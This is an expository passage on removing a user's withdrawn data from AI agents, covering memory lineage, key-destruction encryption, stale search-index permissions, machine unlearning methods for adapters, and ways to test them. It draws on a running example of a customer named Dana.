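Ordinary databases also leave deleted data behind. When a program deletes a row from SQLite, a widely used database, SQLite normally marks the space as free but leaves the text there until it reuses the space. Developers can switch on a setting that overwrites deleted text with zeros. That setting wouldn't have solved the problem that Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found in mem0, an open-source memory system for agents. They gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then used its delete command on every memory about the secrets. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three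 were still in mem0's files. One reason is that mem0 copies the text of each deleted memory into a history file.

Backups are harder still, because a company may be unable to edit them. It can instead encrypt data before storing it and later destroy the key, which makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable at once. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose this for embeddings. No copy of the key can survive, and they warn that deleting one from SQLite can leave it in a free page. If the key is in the same backup as the data, the data can still be decrypted. Destroying the key to Dana's message also leaves a summary readable if the summary has its own key.

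### Finding everything made from a message

One way to find derived copies is to search for text that resembles the deleted message. Ohrimenko tried this with a model that could otherwise see the whole conversation. At one setting, the model still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. A broader search removed nearly all the deleted facts but cut accuracy on the others to 25.8%.

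Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, keeps the lineage instead, by recording which earlier messages were in the context each time the model writes a reply. To delete a message, it removes that message and every later reply linked to it, directly or through other replies. In the main test with personal facts, correct answers about the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, while accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%.

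A memory must be removed if any route leads to it from the withdrawn message, no matter how many other messages support it. This is the opposite of VERA's rule for authority, under which one surviving route is enough to keep the authority.

DeLLM also limits how far a deletion can spread by giving the model at most five relevant messages for each question. If the model always saw the previous exchange, every reply would depend on the one before it, and deleting one message would require deleting the rest of the conversation.

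The order of repairs matters too. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws everything derived from the deleted item, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, so the agent never works from an outdated summary. The method depends on complete records of the links between items and what was derived from them. When the researchers removed 1% of the recorded links, the leakage rate was 17.7%.

C's copy needs the same treatment. *MemTX* (2026) quarantines copies shared with other agents, as it does summaries and profiles, and rebuilds them from the surviving sources. If an agent has already acted on the withdrawn information, MemTX reverses the action where possible and otherwise records that it can't be undone. But C runs at another company, so A's company may only be able to ask that company to delete C's copy.

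### Linera: destroying one key

DeLLM and the other repair systems have to find each copy and rely on the storage software to delete it. Linera, a system Ameur and colleagues proposed in November 2026, makes derived copies unreadable without having to find them.

When a model writes a memory, Linera first lists as the memory's parents everything the model could see at that moment, including new messages, recent conversation and older memories that the software had retrieved. It doesn't try to work out which of them the model used. The parents of A's summary are therefore all the messages in A's context when it wrote the summary, and the profile entry has the summary as one of its parents.

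Linera encrypts each item with its own key. A message's key comes from a master secret, S, and a memory's key also depends on the keys of all its parents:

```
key of a message = F(S, message's label)
key of a memory  = hash(keys of all its parents, F(S, memory's label))
```

F turns the master secret and an item's random label into a value that nobody can guess, and nobody can run the hash backwards. Software needs the keys of all the summary's parents, including the key to the clinic's message, to read the summary. It needs the key to the summary to read the profile entry.

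When Dana withdraws the message, Linera changes S so that it can still produce every value except the one for that message. It can do this because S is the top of a tree. Hashing a secret in two different ways gives the two secrets below it, and the bottom row contains the values for individual items. A tree for four items looks like this:

```
            top
          /     \
      left       right
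      /  \       /   \
     1    2     3     4
```

At first Linera needs to store only the secret "top". To forget item 1, it stores the secrets "2" and "right" and destroys "top". It can still compute 3 and 4 from "right", but it can't compute 1 from the secrets it has left. The real tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 stored secrets.

Without the key to the clinic's message, nobody can compute the key to the summary, the extracted fact or the profile entry. The encrypted copies in free pages and in the 9:45 backup also become unreadable. Linera encrypts embeddings in groups. Each group's key depends on the keys of all its members, so old copies of the group are unreadable without one member's key. Linera then rebuilds the group from the remaining memories.

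An old copy of S would undo all this, and the security proof assumes that an attacker never obtained one, so ordinary backups must not include S. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping S in secure hardware, which is practical because S is small.

They tested the method by planting 71 secrets, such as a door code and an invented name, in ten long conversations. The language model Qwen2.5-7B then wrote summaries and facts, and copied the exact secret into at least one of them in 60 cases. The researchers deleted the original messages in several ways and gave a simulated attacker every file and all the current keys:

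| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| One key for each group of sessions | 67 |
| Linera, with only the likely sources as parents | 13 |
| Linera, with everything the model saw as parents | 0 |

A secret counted as recovered if the attacker found the code or the name, or if a surviving memory made from the message still mentioned the topic. Separate keys helped little because the model had already copied the secrets into memories with other keys.

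### How much else disappears

Under Linera's broad rule, a memory becomes unreadable when anyone withdraws any message behind it. Suppose f messages lie behind a memory, directly or through earlier memories, and people withdraw each message independently with probability p. The memory survives only if all f messages do, which has a probability of

```
(1 − p)^f
```

If people withdraw 1% of messages, and a memory is deleted when any of its source messages is withdrawn, a memory based on 130 messages has about a 27% chance of being kept (0.99^130). A memory based on four messages has about a 96% chance (0.99^4).

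| Messages behind each memory | Memories lost if p = 1% | Memories lost if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 34% |
| 16 | 15% | 81% |
| 130 | 73% | more than 99.9% |

The measurements came close to this. When Qwen summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory drew on an average of 181.5 messages, though the number varied a lot. Applying the formula to each memory separately predicted a 77.2% loss when the researchers deleted 1% of messages, and the actual loss was 73.0%.

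Using earlier summaries increases the loss because each one adds all its own sources. When Qwen instead extracted facts from four messages at a time and read no earlier memories, the loss was only 3.8%. Answers based on these facts were also better before any deletion, scoring 31.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 27.8 for answers based on session summaries.

Default settings in existing software can make the losses severe. When the researchers added Linera to mem0 and deleted two of the six messages, only one of 11 memories remained, because mem0 gives its model up to ten earlier messages each time it writes a memory.

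Re-derivation, in which the model rewrites the affected memories from the remaining messages, can often recover most of what the system lost. Deleting 1% of messages lowered the score for session summaries from 27.8 to 13.8. Re-derivation brought it back to 27.9 and took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. After a 10% deletion, it raised the score from 2.0 to 27.3. The new memories come only from surviving messages, so they don't bring back what Dana withdrew unless another message repeats it.

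Re-derivation works only if the company still has the other messages. A company that discards messages once it has summarised them, perhaps to protect privacy, could not rebuild the summary.

### Everything the model saw, or only the likely sources

The alternative is to attribute each memory to a few likely sources. Ameur and colleagues tested a version that selects the three items in the model's context whose embeddings are closest to the memory's. In a smaller test, deleting 35 secrets erased 56 items under this rule and 526 under the broad rule.

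But it misses some sources. It left clues to three of those 35 secrets, and to 13 of the 71 in the larger test. For example, a model can add a detail about Dana's back to a summary that is mostly about hotels. The summary's embedding may then be closest to three messages about hotels, and the message that the detail came from would be missed.

The broad rule instead deletes too much. If the instruction about Dana's back was in C's context when C wrote a note about Omar's hotel, Omar loses the note even though he hasn't withdrawn anything. This resembles over-revocation, but it is easier to repair than a missed source because C can write the note again from Omar's own messages. When a source is missed, nobody may know that the information is still there.

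The broad rule therefore seems better for medical details, passwords and anything a company is legally required to erase. Attribution may be good enough for an outdated seat preference, where a leftover trace does little harm. Ohrimenko also allows for looser rules in some applications, and suggests showing people what a request would delete before they confirm it.

The choice matters less when each memory has few sources. With four-message windows, attribution left no clues to any of the 71 secrets, and the broad rule had little downside. C could also avoid much of the problem by using separate contexts for Dana and Omar.

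### Repeated facts, other copies and model weights

Lineage shows what data a model received, but not which messages contain the same information. If Dana also told A about her back in a chat, destroying the key to the clinic's message leaves that chat readable. A message can also reveal the information indirectly. Someone who asks an assistant to forget that they live in Paris may also have said that they run beside the Seine. A company can search for related messages and ask the person which ones to delete, but the search may miss some.

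Linera also can't reach text that has left the system in readable form. If A emailed a hotel to ask for a firm mattress because of Dana's back, the hotel still has the email. Linera can't reach C's copy either, which C's company stores under its own keys. Even inside A's company, a tool that reads memories without going through Linera can create copies with no recorded parents.

An agent may also be able to get the information back. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that information removed from an agent's memory can survive in the model's weights, or return when the agent looks it up with a tool. If A can still open Dana's mailbox, it could read the clinic's message again right after its company deleted everything made from it. The company should therefore revoke A's access to the mailbox before it starts deleting. Deleting a memory still won't change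 the adapter if the developer has already trained it on that memory.

### Permission changes that a search index has missed

Sometimes a person loses access to a document without anyone requesting a deletion. Suppose Dana keeps her travel documents in a shared folder on SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service, and has let Omar read them. At 10:00 she removes his access to the folder. Omar's assistant, B, uses a search index instead of opening the folder. The index contains text from the documents and a list of who may see each one. Until somebody updates the list, B can still find Dana's documents for Omar.

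An outdated list resembles a cached permission decision, except that it may have no expiry time. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, if Dana changes the permissions of a single file that has its own settings, the index picks up the change the next time it successfully updates from SharePoint. If she changes the permissions of a folder and the files inherit them, the index doesn't detect the change automatically, and it uses the old permissions until an administrator requests a refresh. Dana changed the folder's permissions, so Omar's access through B could last indefinitely.

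Other products have updated permissions on a schedule. Microsoft warned that permission changes in some outside data sources connected to Microsoft 365 Copilot could take up to 24 hours, because the index updated permissions only when it read the whole source again. *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025, updated October 2026) lists more frequent permission updates as launched.

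A safer method is to check permissions again when someone searches. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a service that first uses its stored list to find documents the person could see at the last update, then checks with SharePoint whether the person can still open each one. Permission changes usually take effect within about two minutes, and if the check fails, the service leaves the document out. Because the service relies on B's software to identify the searcher, AWS warns companies not to use it as their only access control.

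The second check covers only documents in the index. If B summarised one of Dana's documents at 9:50, the summary is in B's memory, and nothing connects it to the folder's permissions. To remove it, B's company would have to record the document as a parent of the summary and delete the summary when Omar loses access.

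## Removing withdrawn data from fine-tuned weights

Deleting Dana's messages, notes and embeddings doesn't change A's adapter. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models, and A's company could delete the adapter, but it would also lose what the adapter learned from other customers' transcripts. Machine unlearning tries to remove only what the adapter learned from Dana.

### The model that would have existed

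The usual target is the model the company would have if it had never used Dana's data. Training involves chance, so there is no single such model. For example, software shuffles the transcripts, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define unlearning as successful if every possible model is as likely to result from training with Dana's data and then unlearning it as from training without it. A method that achieves this is exact. Approximate methods aim for a model that behaves like the target, usually without any guarantee of how close they come.

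The company can't find Dana's data in the weights and delete it, as it could with a row in a database. Training software measures the model's error on an example and slightly adjusts all the adapter's weights to reduce it. The next adjustment starts from the new weights, so once the software has trained on Dana's example, later adjustments for other people's examples also depend on it.

A model with one weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a value set by that example. Dana's example moves it halfway to 8, so it becomes 4. The next customer's example moves it halfway to 2, so it becomes 3. Without Dana's example, the weight would have gone from 0 to 1. The company may have recorded that her example added 4, but subtracting 4 from 3 gives −1 instead of 1.

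Statistical methods can estimate how much one example affected a model's predictions. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that these estimates take a lot of computation, and that nobody has a clear way to turn them into corrections to the weights of a large network.

### Methods that need preparation

Four methods avoid the problem by never having to find Dana's influence. Each depends on something the company did, or kept, before she withdrew.

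| Method | What the company needs beforehand | What it does after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The other customers' data and the starting model | Trains again without Dana's data |
| Sharded training | Separate models for separate parts of the data | Retrains the models that used her data |
| An adapter for each customer | Adapters that each learned from one customer | Deletes hers |
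| Exact replay | A log of training and a checkpoint from before her data | Repeats training from the checkpoint |

Full retraining is impractical for many large base models but may be practical for an adapter. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) fine-tuned a model with about 1.5 billion weights on 4,000 short examples in 29 minutes, using one graphics processor. If A's company has a similar amount of data, retraining would be the simplest way to handle Dana's withdrawal. The company could also collect several customers' withdrawals and retrain once for all of them. But it can't retrain if it has deleted the transcripts.

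### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The company divides its data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws an example, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

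Suppose training on all the transcripts takes 100 hours. With ten equal shards, each model takes about ten hours, so removing one transcript costs ten hours instead of 100. But Dana has probably contributed more than one. If the company assigned transcripts to shards at random, the average number of shards that contain at least one of her k transcripts is

```
10 × (1 − 0.9^k)
```

| Dana's transcripts | Average number of shards to retrain | Hours |
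|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 88 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 99 |

With 50 transcripts, the company would save almost no time. If it put all of a customer's transcripts in the same shard, retraining would take ten hours no matter how many she had contributed.

Slicing shortens retraining further. The company divides each shard's data into slices, adds them one at a time, and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, before adding each slice. It can then retrain from the last checkpoint saved before Dana's data was added. If there are ten slices, and each stage trains on all the slices added so far for the same number of passes, removing a transcript from the last slice would take less than two hours. Removing one from a randomly chosen slice would take about seven hours on average.

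The savings in Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments were smaller than these figures suggest, partly because they handled several requests at once. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing eight examples from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model was trained on too few pictures. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the drop to about two points. An adapter has the same advantage because its base model has already been trained on language. But using ten adapters would mean running the model ten times for every reply.

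Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, proposed a way to retrain fewer shards. Before training, their software groups similar examples and, where it can, puts those likely to have a large effect on the model together. They report that a typical request then affects two to four of ten shards, compared with eight or nine under random assignment. The lower figure comes from an experiment that removed every picture of a cat, and these pictures are similar to one another. In three other experiments, including one that removed 500 pictures spread evenly over ten categories, seven or eight shards needed retraining. Even in the cat experiment, the time fell only from 86.7 minutes to 81.2.

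None of their tests used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Dana's transcripts may also have little in common apart from the customer, so grouping transcripts by customer seems more useful for A's company than grouping them by similarity.

The IDSISA design also lets the retrained model learn from the predictions of models whose shards didn't contain the withdrawn data. In the cat experiment, this helped raise accuracy on the remaining pictures from 83.2% to 84.7%. But it means the shards are no longer isolated. If shard 5's model learned from shard 3's, and someone later withdraws data from shard 3, both need retraining, along with any model that has since learned from shard 5's. In a stress test of eight successive requests, five spread to further shards and two required retraining all ten.

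SISA's guarantee also assumes that people decide whether to withdraw without reacting to changes in the model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who sees no reason to ask for deletion when a company releases a model. The company then updates it several times as other people withdraw, and Alice asks for deletion after finding that it now repeats her personal information. Earlier research had shown that SISA's guarantee fails for requests like hers. Who withdraws depends partly on how training happened to turn out, so the remaining models can carry information about the deleted data. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single person's data.

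### An adapter for each customer

If A's company trained a separate adapter for each customer, it could remove Dana's influence by deleting a file. This is practical because adapters are small. A common type, called LoRA, leaves each grid of base weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow grids:

```
weights in use = W + (U × V)
```

A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If U has eight columns and V has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Training on Dana's transcripts changes only U and V. When the company deletes U and V, W is exactly as it was before she signed up.

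The disadvantage is that nothing A learns from one customer can help another. If Dana's adapter learned from her transcripts how to rebook a cancelled flight, Omar's would have to learn it separately. With one adapter for each group of customers, those in the same group could benefit from each other's data, but when Dana left, the company would have to retrain her group's adapter or delete it for the whole group.

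Abdullah X mentions two systems that use related ideas. LMEraser divides private data among separate sets of learned prompts, which, like an adapter, steer a fixed model. S3T trains different layers of a model on different slices of the data, so a company can switch off the layers trained on a withdrawn slice.

### Replaying the original training

Abdullah X's own method keeps a single model. For every small batch, the software logs which examples it used and in what order, the random seed, the size of the adjustment, and the batch's place in the sequence. The company also keeps a checkpoint from before the withdrawn data was first used in training.

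After a withdrawal, the software loads that checkpoint and repeats the training that followed. It replaces each of Dana's examples with a dummy example that has no effect on the weights. Every other example keeps its original place and random seed. The result is one version of the target, the same training run with Dana's examples blanked out.

In the largest test, Abdullah X replayed the training of a model with 2.8 billion weights without a random 5% of the examples. The replay matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The two runs shared most of their code, so a fault in that code could have affected both. The match also depended on using the same hardware and software. When Abdullah X removed the examples from a smaller model's batches instead of replacing them with dummies, the weights differed, even though the remaining data was the same.

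The log for the largest model took up about four megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint, so storing it is cheap. Replaying it often isn't. If m withdrawn examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the average share of training that the company has to repeat is about

```
m / (m + 1)
```

Removing one example means repeating half the training on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. Removing the random 5% took 3,136 seconds, while the original training took 3,183. Replay saves more when the withdrawn examples all came late in training. In one such test, it repeated only 41% of the steps.

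If Dana joined recently and A's company trains on transcripts in date order, replay could therefore be quick. But the company can't create the log for an adapter it has already trained. It must also delete any checkpoints saved after Dana's data first appeared, because that data influenced them.

### Adjusting a model that is already trained

If a company has made no preparations and can't afford to retrain, it can try to adjust the weights it has. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the withdrawn text less likely. But it has no natural stopping point, so the adjustments continue long after the model has stopped producing the text, and its output soon becomes gibberish.

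Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed a gentler version, known as NPO. It adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

```
loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)
```

The average is over the withdrawn examples. Suppose one of them asks which seat Dana prefers and answers "Aisle, because of her back". Then p_new is the probability the model being adjusted gives to that answer, and p_old is the probability the original model gave it. The ratio starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. The developer chooses β, a positive number that controls how soon the push weakens.

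The strength of the push, compared with gradient ascent, is

```
2r / (1 + r), where r = (p_new / p_old)^β
```

This also starts at 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the push has almost disappeared by the time the answer is 1,000 times less likely. With β set to 0.1, the push still has 67% of its original strength at that point. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

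Developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for still predicting the data they want to keep. With this term, NPO gave reasonable results on a test of forgetting half of a set of invented authors, while earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth. NPO also saves work when there are thousands of examples because, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes, the developer doesn't have to write replacement answers.

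However, NPO's formula doesn't directly optimize for matching a model that had never seen Dana's data. Such a model would still answer "aisle" some of the time, because many travellers prefer it. NPO keeps lowering the probability of her answer, and can push it below what that model would give. An unusually low probability of "aisle" would itself be a trace of Dana's data.

### Finding the right records

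NPO needs a list of the examples to forget, and researchers usually test it on datasets where that list already exists. A company may have to work out the list itself, because training software often joins documents together and converts them into numbers without recording who wrote each one.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a program that records who contributed to each training example. Xue tested it on Chinese Wikipedia, whose edit history names the contributors. In a sample of 10,000 examples, one contributor had worked on 99. Without the program, the only way to be sure of removing those 99 would have been to discard all 10,000, or 101 times as many. For a bot that had edited 7,953 of the examples, discarding everything would have removed only 1.3 times as many as necessary. The program has to run while a company is preparing its data, because it can't recover authorship information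 that has already been lost.

Xue then tested whether an accurate list leads to better unlearning. Xue fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion weights on questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, then used NPO to remove three contributors' examples, one contributor at a time. For comparison, Xue removed equal numbers of randomly chosen examples. The table shows the model's perplexity on the retained text (higher means worse predictions) and the share of the contributor's answers that the model could still complete from a partial prompt.

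| Contributor | Perplexity after removing the right examples | Perplexity after removing random ones | Contributor's answers still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternetArchiveBot | 7.0 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Fozuxilai | 6.3 | 7.5 | 88% |
| Ohtashinichiro | 6.5 | 7.4 | 79% |

Before unlearning, the model had a perplexity of 5.0 and could complete 76% of the answers. So unlearning made the model worse at predicting text nobody had asked to remove, although choosing the right examples limited the damage. It made no consistent difference to another measure, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Xue ran each test only once and measured the damage on slightly different text each time. For two of the contributors, removing every example from the pages they had worked on did even less damage than removing only their own examples.

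The last column is more worrying for Dana because at least half of the answers were still recoverable. Wikipedia is a hard case, since several contributors may have written about the same facts, and the settings may have been too weak. But a company that ran NPO on an accurate list of Dana's transcripts couldn't assume that her details were gone.

### Removing data and suppressing answers

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) looked for this leftover information in image classifiers. After making a classifier forget one category, such as aeroplanes, they froze all its layers except the last and trained a new last layer on pictures from every category, including the forgotten one. If the frozen layers still separated aeroplanes from everything else, the new layer could easily learn to recognise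 them.

| Program | Accuracy on the forgotten category | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Retrained on random labels for that category | 0% | 92% |
| A form of gradient ascent | 0% | 67% |
| Trained from scratch without that category | 0% | 77% |

Random labels reduced accuracy to zero mainly by changing the last layer, and adjusting only that layer worked about as well. The 92% figure overstates what the model retained. A model never trained on the category still reached 77% (bottom row), because shapes and textures learned from other pictures helped it recognise the category. Only the part above 77% suggests that information was left behind. On a similar test with 100 categories, the model given random labels scored below the one trained from scratch.

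*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A filter could stop A from mentioning Dana's back while leaving the adapter unchanged. If the company instead retrained the adapter without her transcripts, A might still mention her back because her sister had written about it, or because it guessed from her choice of seats. In a 2025 paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers shouldn't treat unlearning as a general solution to privacy, copyright and safety problems.

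Abdullah X's results fit this argument. After an exact replay without 400 examples, a model's scores on questions about those examples had barely changed. The experiment can't show why, though the model may never have learned much from them. Either way, an exact deletion doesn't have to visibly change a model's behaviour.

The best defence of approximate methods is that exact removal is often unnecessary. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) ask whether complete removal is achievable or even necessary. They note that data protection law may demand it, but that suppression may be enough to stop a model from giving out dangerous information. Approximate methods also work on models whose developers didn't prepare for removal, while the exact alternatives to retraining require that preparation. Gao and colleagues' own figures show that finding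 useful information inside a model doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

This view also has some legal support. Under the EDPB's test, whether a model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could get personal data out of it, not on how the company trained it. If an approximate method made that chance insignificant, the law might not require more. But it is hard to show that a method has done this. Ren and colleagues classify NPO as an attempt at removal, but they cite growing evidence that such methods may work more like suppression. Suppressed information may return if someone trains the model further.

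Suppression would probably be good enough for an outdated seat preference, but there is little reason to accept it for Dana's medical details when they are in an adapter that A's company can retrain in an afternoon.

### When safety training came afterwards

Removing data from a model can also disturb what the model learned later. Suppose A's company trained the adapter on customers' transcripts and then trained it to refuse when one customer asks for another's details. The refusals may depend on what the model had learned about those customers. If Dana withdraws, the company wants to remove her data without weakening the refusals.

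One approach is to record how much training on Dana's data changed each weight and then subtract that change. This works if her data came last, but later training can make the result wrong. In the one-weight example, her data added 4, later training reduced the total to 3, and subtracting 4 gave −1 instead of 1.

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, estimates how much of the original change is left after the later training. Let w be the weights before the private data, d the change it caused, and T the safety training, so that T(w + d) is the finished model and T(w) is the target. Sweeney runs the safety training once more, starting from w − d, and calculates

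```
surviving change = (T(w + d) − T(w − d)) / 2
```

In the example, w is 0, d is 4, and T moves a weight halfway to 2. T(4) is 3 and T(−4) is −1, so the surviving change is 2. Subtracting 2 from the finished weight of 3 gives the target, 1.

With one weight, subtracting half of the recorded change would also have worked. But real safety training alters the effect differently from one weight to the next, so no single fraction is right for all of them. Sweeney proves that subtracting any multiple of the recorded change then leaves an error roughly proportional to the size of that change. Subtracting the exact surviving change leaves an error that shrinks with the square of that size, so halving the recorded change cuts the error to about a quarter.

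The difference between the surviving change and the recorded one is what Sweeney calls a process sidecar. In practice, the method subtracts the recorded change and the sidecar in separately adjustable amounts:

```
edited model = T(w + d) − λ × d − γ × (surviving change − d)
```

Sweeney tried 24 combinations of λ and γ for each model and ruled out any that left the secrets too easy to identify, harmed the model's other skills or made it refuse too rarely. Sweeney then chose the remaining combination with the strongest refusals.

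The experiments used three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Each learned 64 random codes, paired with the names of invented projects, and then learned to refuse questions about those projects. Sweeney scored refusals on a scale where 0 is the finished model before any editing and 1 is the target. Across 20 trials with each model, the sidecar method scored 0.33 to 0.44 higher on average than simple subtraction and did better in all 60 trials. Both methods left the codes almost impossible to tell from decoys. A repeat with new data, which included a model with eight billion weights, gave the same result in all 70 trials.

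On one model, NPO scored −1.33, which means it weakened the refusals. Gradient ascent averaged −43.4. Simply making private text less likely can therefore damage the training meant to protect it.

To use Sweeney's method, A's company would need to have kept the weights from before and after training on Dana's data, and everything needed to repeat the safety training exactly. With these, it could instead run the safety training from w, the weights before her data. This would take about as long as the extra run Sweeney's method needs, and would produce the target itself. Sweeney edits the finished model because this preserves features of the released version that a retrained one wouldn't share. That may matter to a company with other software built around the model, but for most companies with the necessary files, repeating the safety training seems simpler. Sweeney also leaves open what happens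 when several people withdraw, when a company repeats its safety training, or when an attacker tries hard to extract the secrets.

### What tests can show afterwards

Dana can't see the adapter's weights. Seeing them wouldn't prove whether her data had been removed, because training on other data can produce the same weights, and repeating the training on the same data can change them. Tests therefore check the model's behavior for signs of her data.

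A membership test estimates whether an example was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. Researchers often report the chance that the test ranks a training example above one the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before unlearning, the membership test in Xue's experiment scored 0.51, even though the model could complete 76% of the answers. A company that relied on the test alone might have concluded that the model had never seen those answers.

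A membership test can also mark data as training data when the model never saw it. Deeraj S K and colleagues trained a model without any pictures of cats, and a membership test still marked 83% of the withheld cat pictures as training data. The model had learned features that cats share with other animals, so it made confident predictions about the cat pictures too. After sharded unlearning, the same test marked only about 40% of them. Taken at face value, these results would mean that sharded unlearning removes the pictures' influence more completely than never training on them.

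In Xue's tests, the score for the right examples rose from 0.51 to between 0.67 and 0.77 after unlearning with NPO. Xue takes this as a sign that the model had memorised them. But NPO itself may have raised the score by making them stand out, in which case someone with access to the model could work out which examples people had withdrawn.

In an extraction test, a tester tries to make the model produce the withdrawn text. If A's adapter gives Dana's frequent-flyer number in reply to a stranger, and A has no other source for it, that is strong evidence that the number is still in the weights. An ordinary answer such as "aisle seat" proves very little, because the model could have guessed it. Failing to extract the text proves even less, because a different prompt might have worked.

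Companies can make both tests more reliable by planting random codes in the data before training. Sweeney's tests compared each true code with 31 decoys. A model that retained nothing of the codes would rank the true one first about 3% of the time, so a much higher rate would show that some trace of them remains. But this test only measures whether the model retains the codes, and Dana's medical details may have left a different kind of trace, especially if several transcripts mention them.

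The fairest comparison is with a model trained without the withdrawn data, because it shows how much of that data a test would appear to find even in a model that never saw it. But a company that has such a model can use it instead of removing the data from the old one. For a large base model, researchers can make the comparison on a smaller version and hope the results carry over.

With exact methods, the evidence comes from the procedure instead of the finished weights. A company can show which examples it left out, which checkpoint it started from and what it ran. Abdullah X's software also records a short code, called a hash, for every important file, and the hash changes if the file does. This exposes accidental changes, but a dishonest company could replace both the file and its hash. An auditor who didn't trust A's company would have to repeat the training or get the hashes from someone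 outside the company who stored them at the time.

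## Influence that has passed to other models and later training data

Removing Dana's data from A's adapter doesn't change anything that people or programs have already made with the adapter. What it learned from her can leave in four ways:

| Route | What carries the influence | Does correcting A's adapter help? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains A on its own successful work | New transcripts | Only until the next round of training |
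| Another company trains a model on A's answers | The answers | Not if that training has already happened |
| Somebody merges the adapter with another or trains it further | Altered weights | Only if they start again from the corrected version |
| Somebody downloads the adapter | An exact copy | No |

### When an agent trains on its own successes

Influence that spreads by the first route can remain even after full retraining. Suppose A learned from Dana's transcripts to book aisle seats without asking, then did the same for other customers, and its developer added transcripts of the successful bookings to the training data. If the developer deletes Dana's transcripts and retrains A on the rest, A will learn the habit again from the other customers' transcripts.

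Ding, Huang and Dong (2026) studied this problem in *When Unlearning Fails*, using models that control robot arms. Five clients, each with its own recordings of robot tasks, trained one model together. In each round, every client trained an adapter on its own recordings and sent it to a server, which averaged the adapters and sent back the result. The clients then used the new model to attempt more tasks and added the successful runs to their recordings. After five rounds, the system received a request to withdraw a set of runs, one client's data or a whole task. The researchers then followed the system for eight more rounds.

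The regeneration rate measures how much of the withdrawn behaviour came back. It is the model's average success rate at that behaviour over the later rounds, divided by its success rate before the request. A rate of 0 means the behaviour did not return, and 1 means it returned completely.

Retraining on the remaining data failed because the data included many runs that the old model had produced. When the researchers withdrew a whole task but kept 20% of the later runs it had influenced, the regeneration rate after retraining was 0.989. The rate stayed at zero when they replaced those runs with runs from a model that had never learned the task. Outside an experiment, nobody can replace the runs this way, because the clients would have to repeat months of work with a model that doesn't exist.

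### Scoring later data by model version

Ding and colleagues' method, MUTE, relies on a ledger that the server keeps during normal operation. For each round, the ledger lists which model version the clients used and when, which clients took part, and how much weight each client's adapter had in the average. The recordings never leave the clients.

After a withdrawal, the server gives a score of 1 to the model version from the round in which the withdrawn data first entered training. It then works forwards through the ledger:

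```
next version's score = (1 − β) × this version's score
                       + β × average score of the clients' training data

score of a run       = 0.6 × score of the version that made it
```

Here β is the relative size of that round's update. If the first version scores 1, β is 0.2 and the training data averages 0.3, the next version scores 0.86 and each of its runs scores about 0.52. Scores fall over time if later rounds use only clean data.

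A client sets aside any run that scores 0.15 or more. It gives less weight to runs that score between 0.05 and 0.15, and uses the rest normally. The runs it sets aside stay on its own device and can return to training if their scores later fall. The factor of 0.6 is deliberately high because a client can replace a good run it set aside by mistake, but a bad run it missed could bring the behaviour back.

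MUTE also changes the model. The client that held the withdrawn data applies the unlearning method NPO and trains on retained data. MUTE then strips from every later update the part that would push the weights back towards what NPO removed.

For the smaller of two models, with one billion weights, these were the results of withdrawing a set of runs:

| Method | Regeneration rate | Success on the remaining tasks |
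|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the retained data | 0.931 | 45.2% |
| MUTE | 0.317 | 41.8% |
| A reference that never saw the data or anything it influenced | 0.623 | 41.3% |

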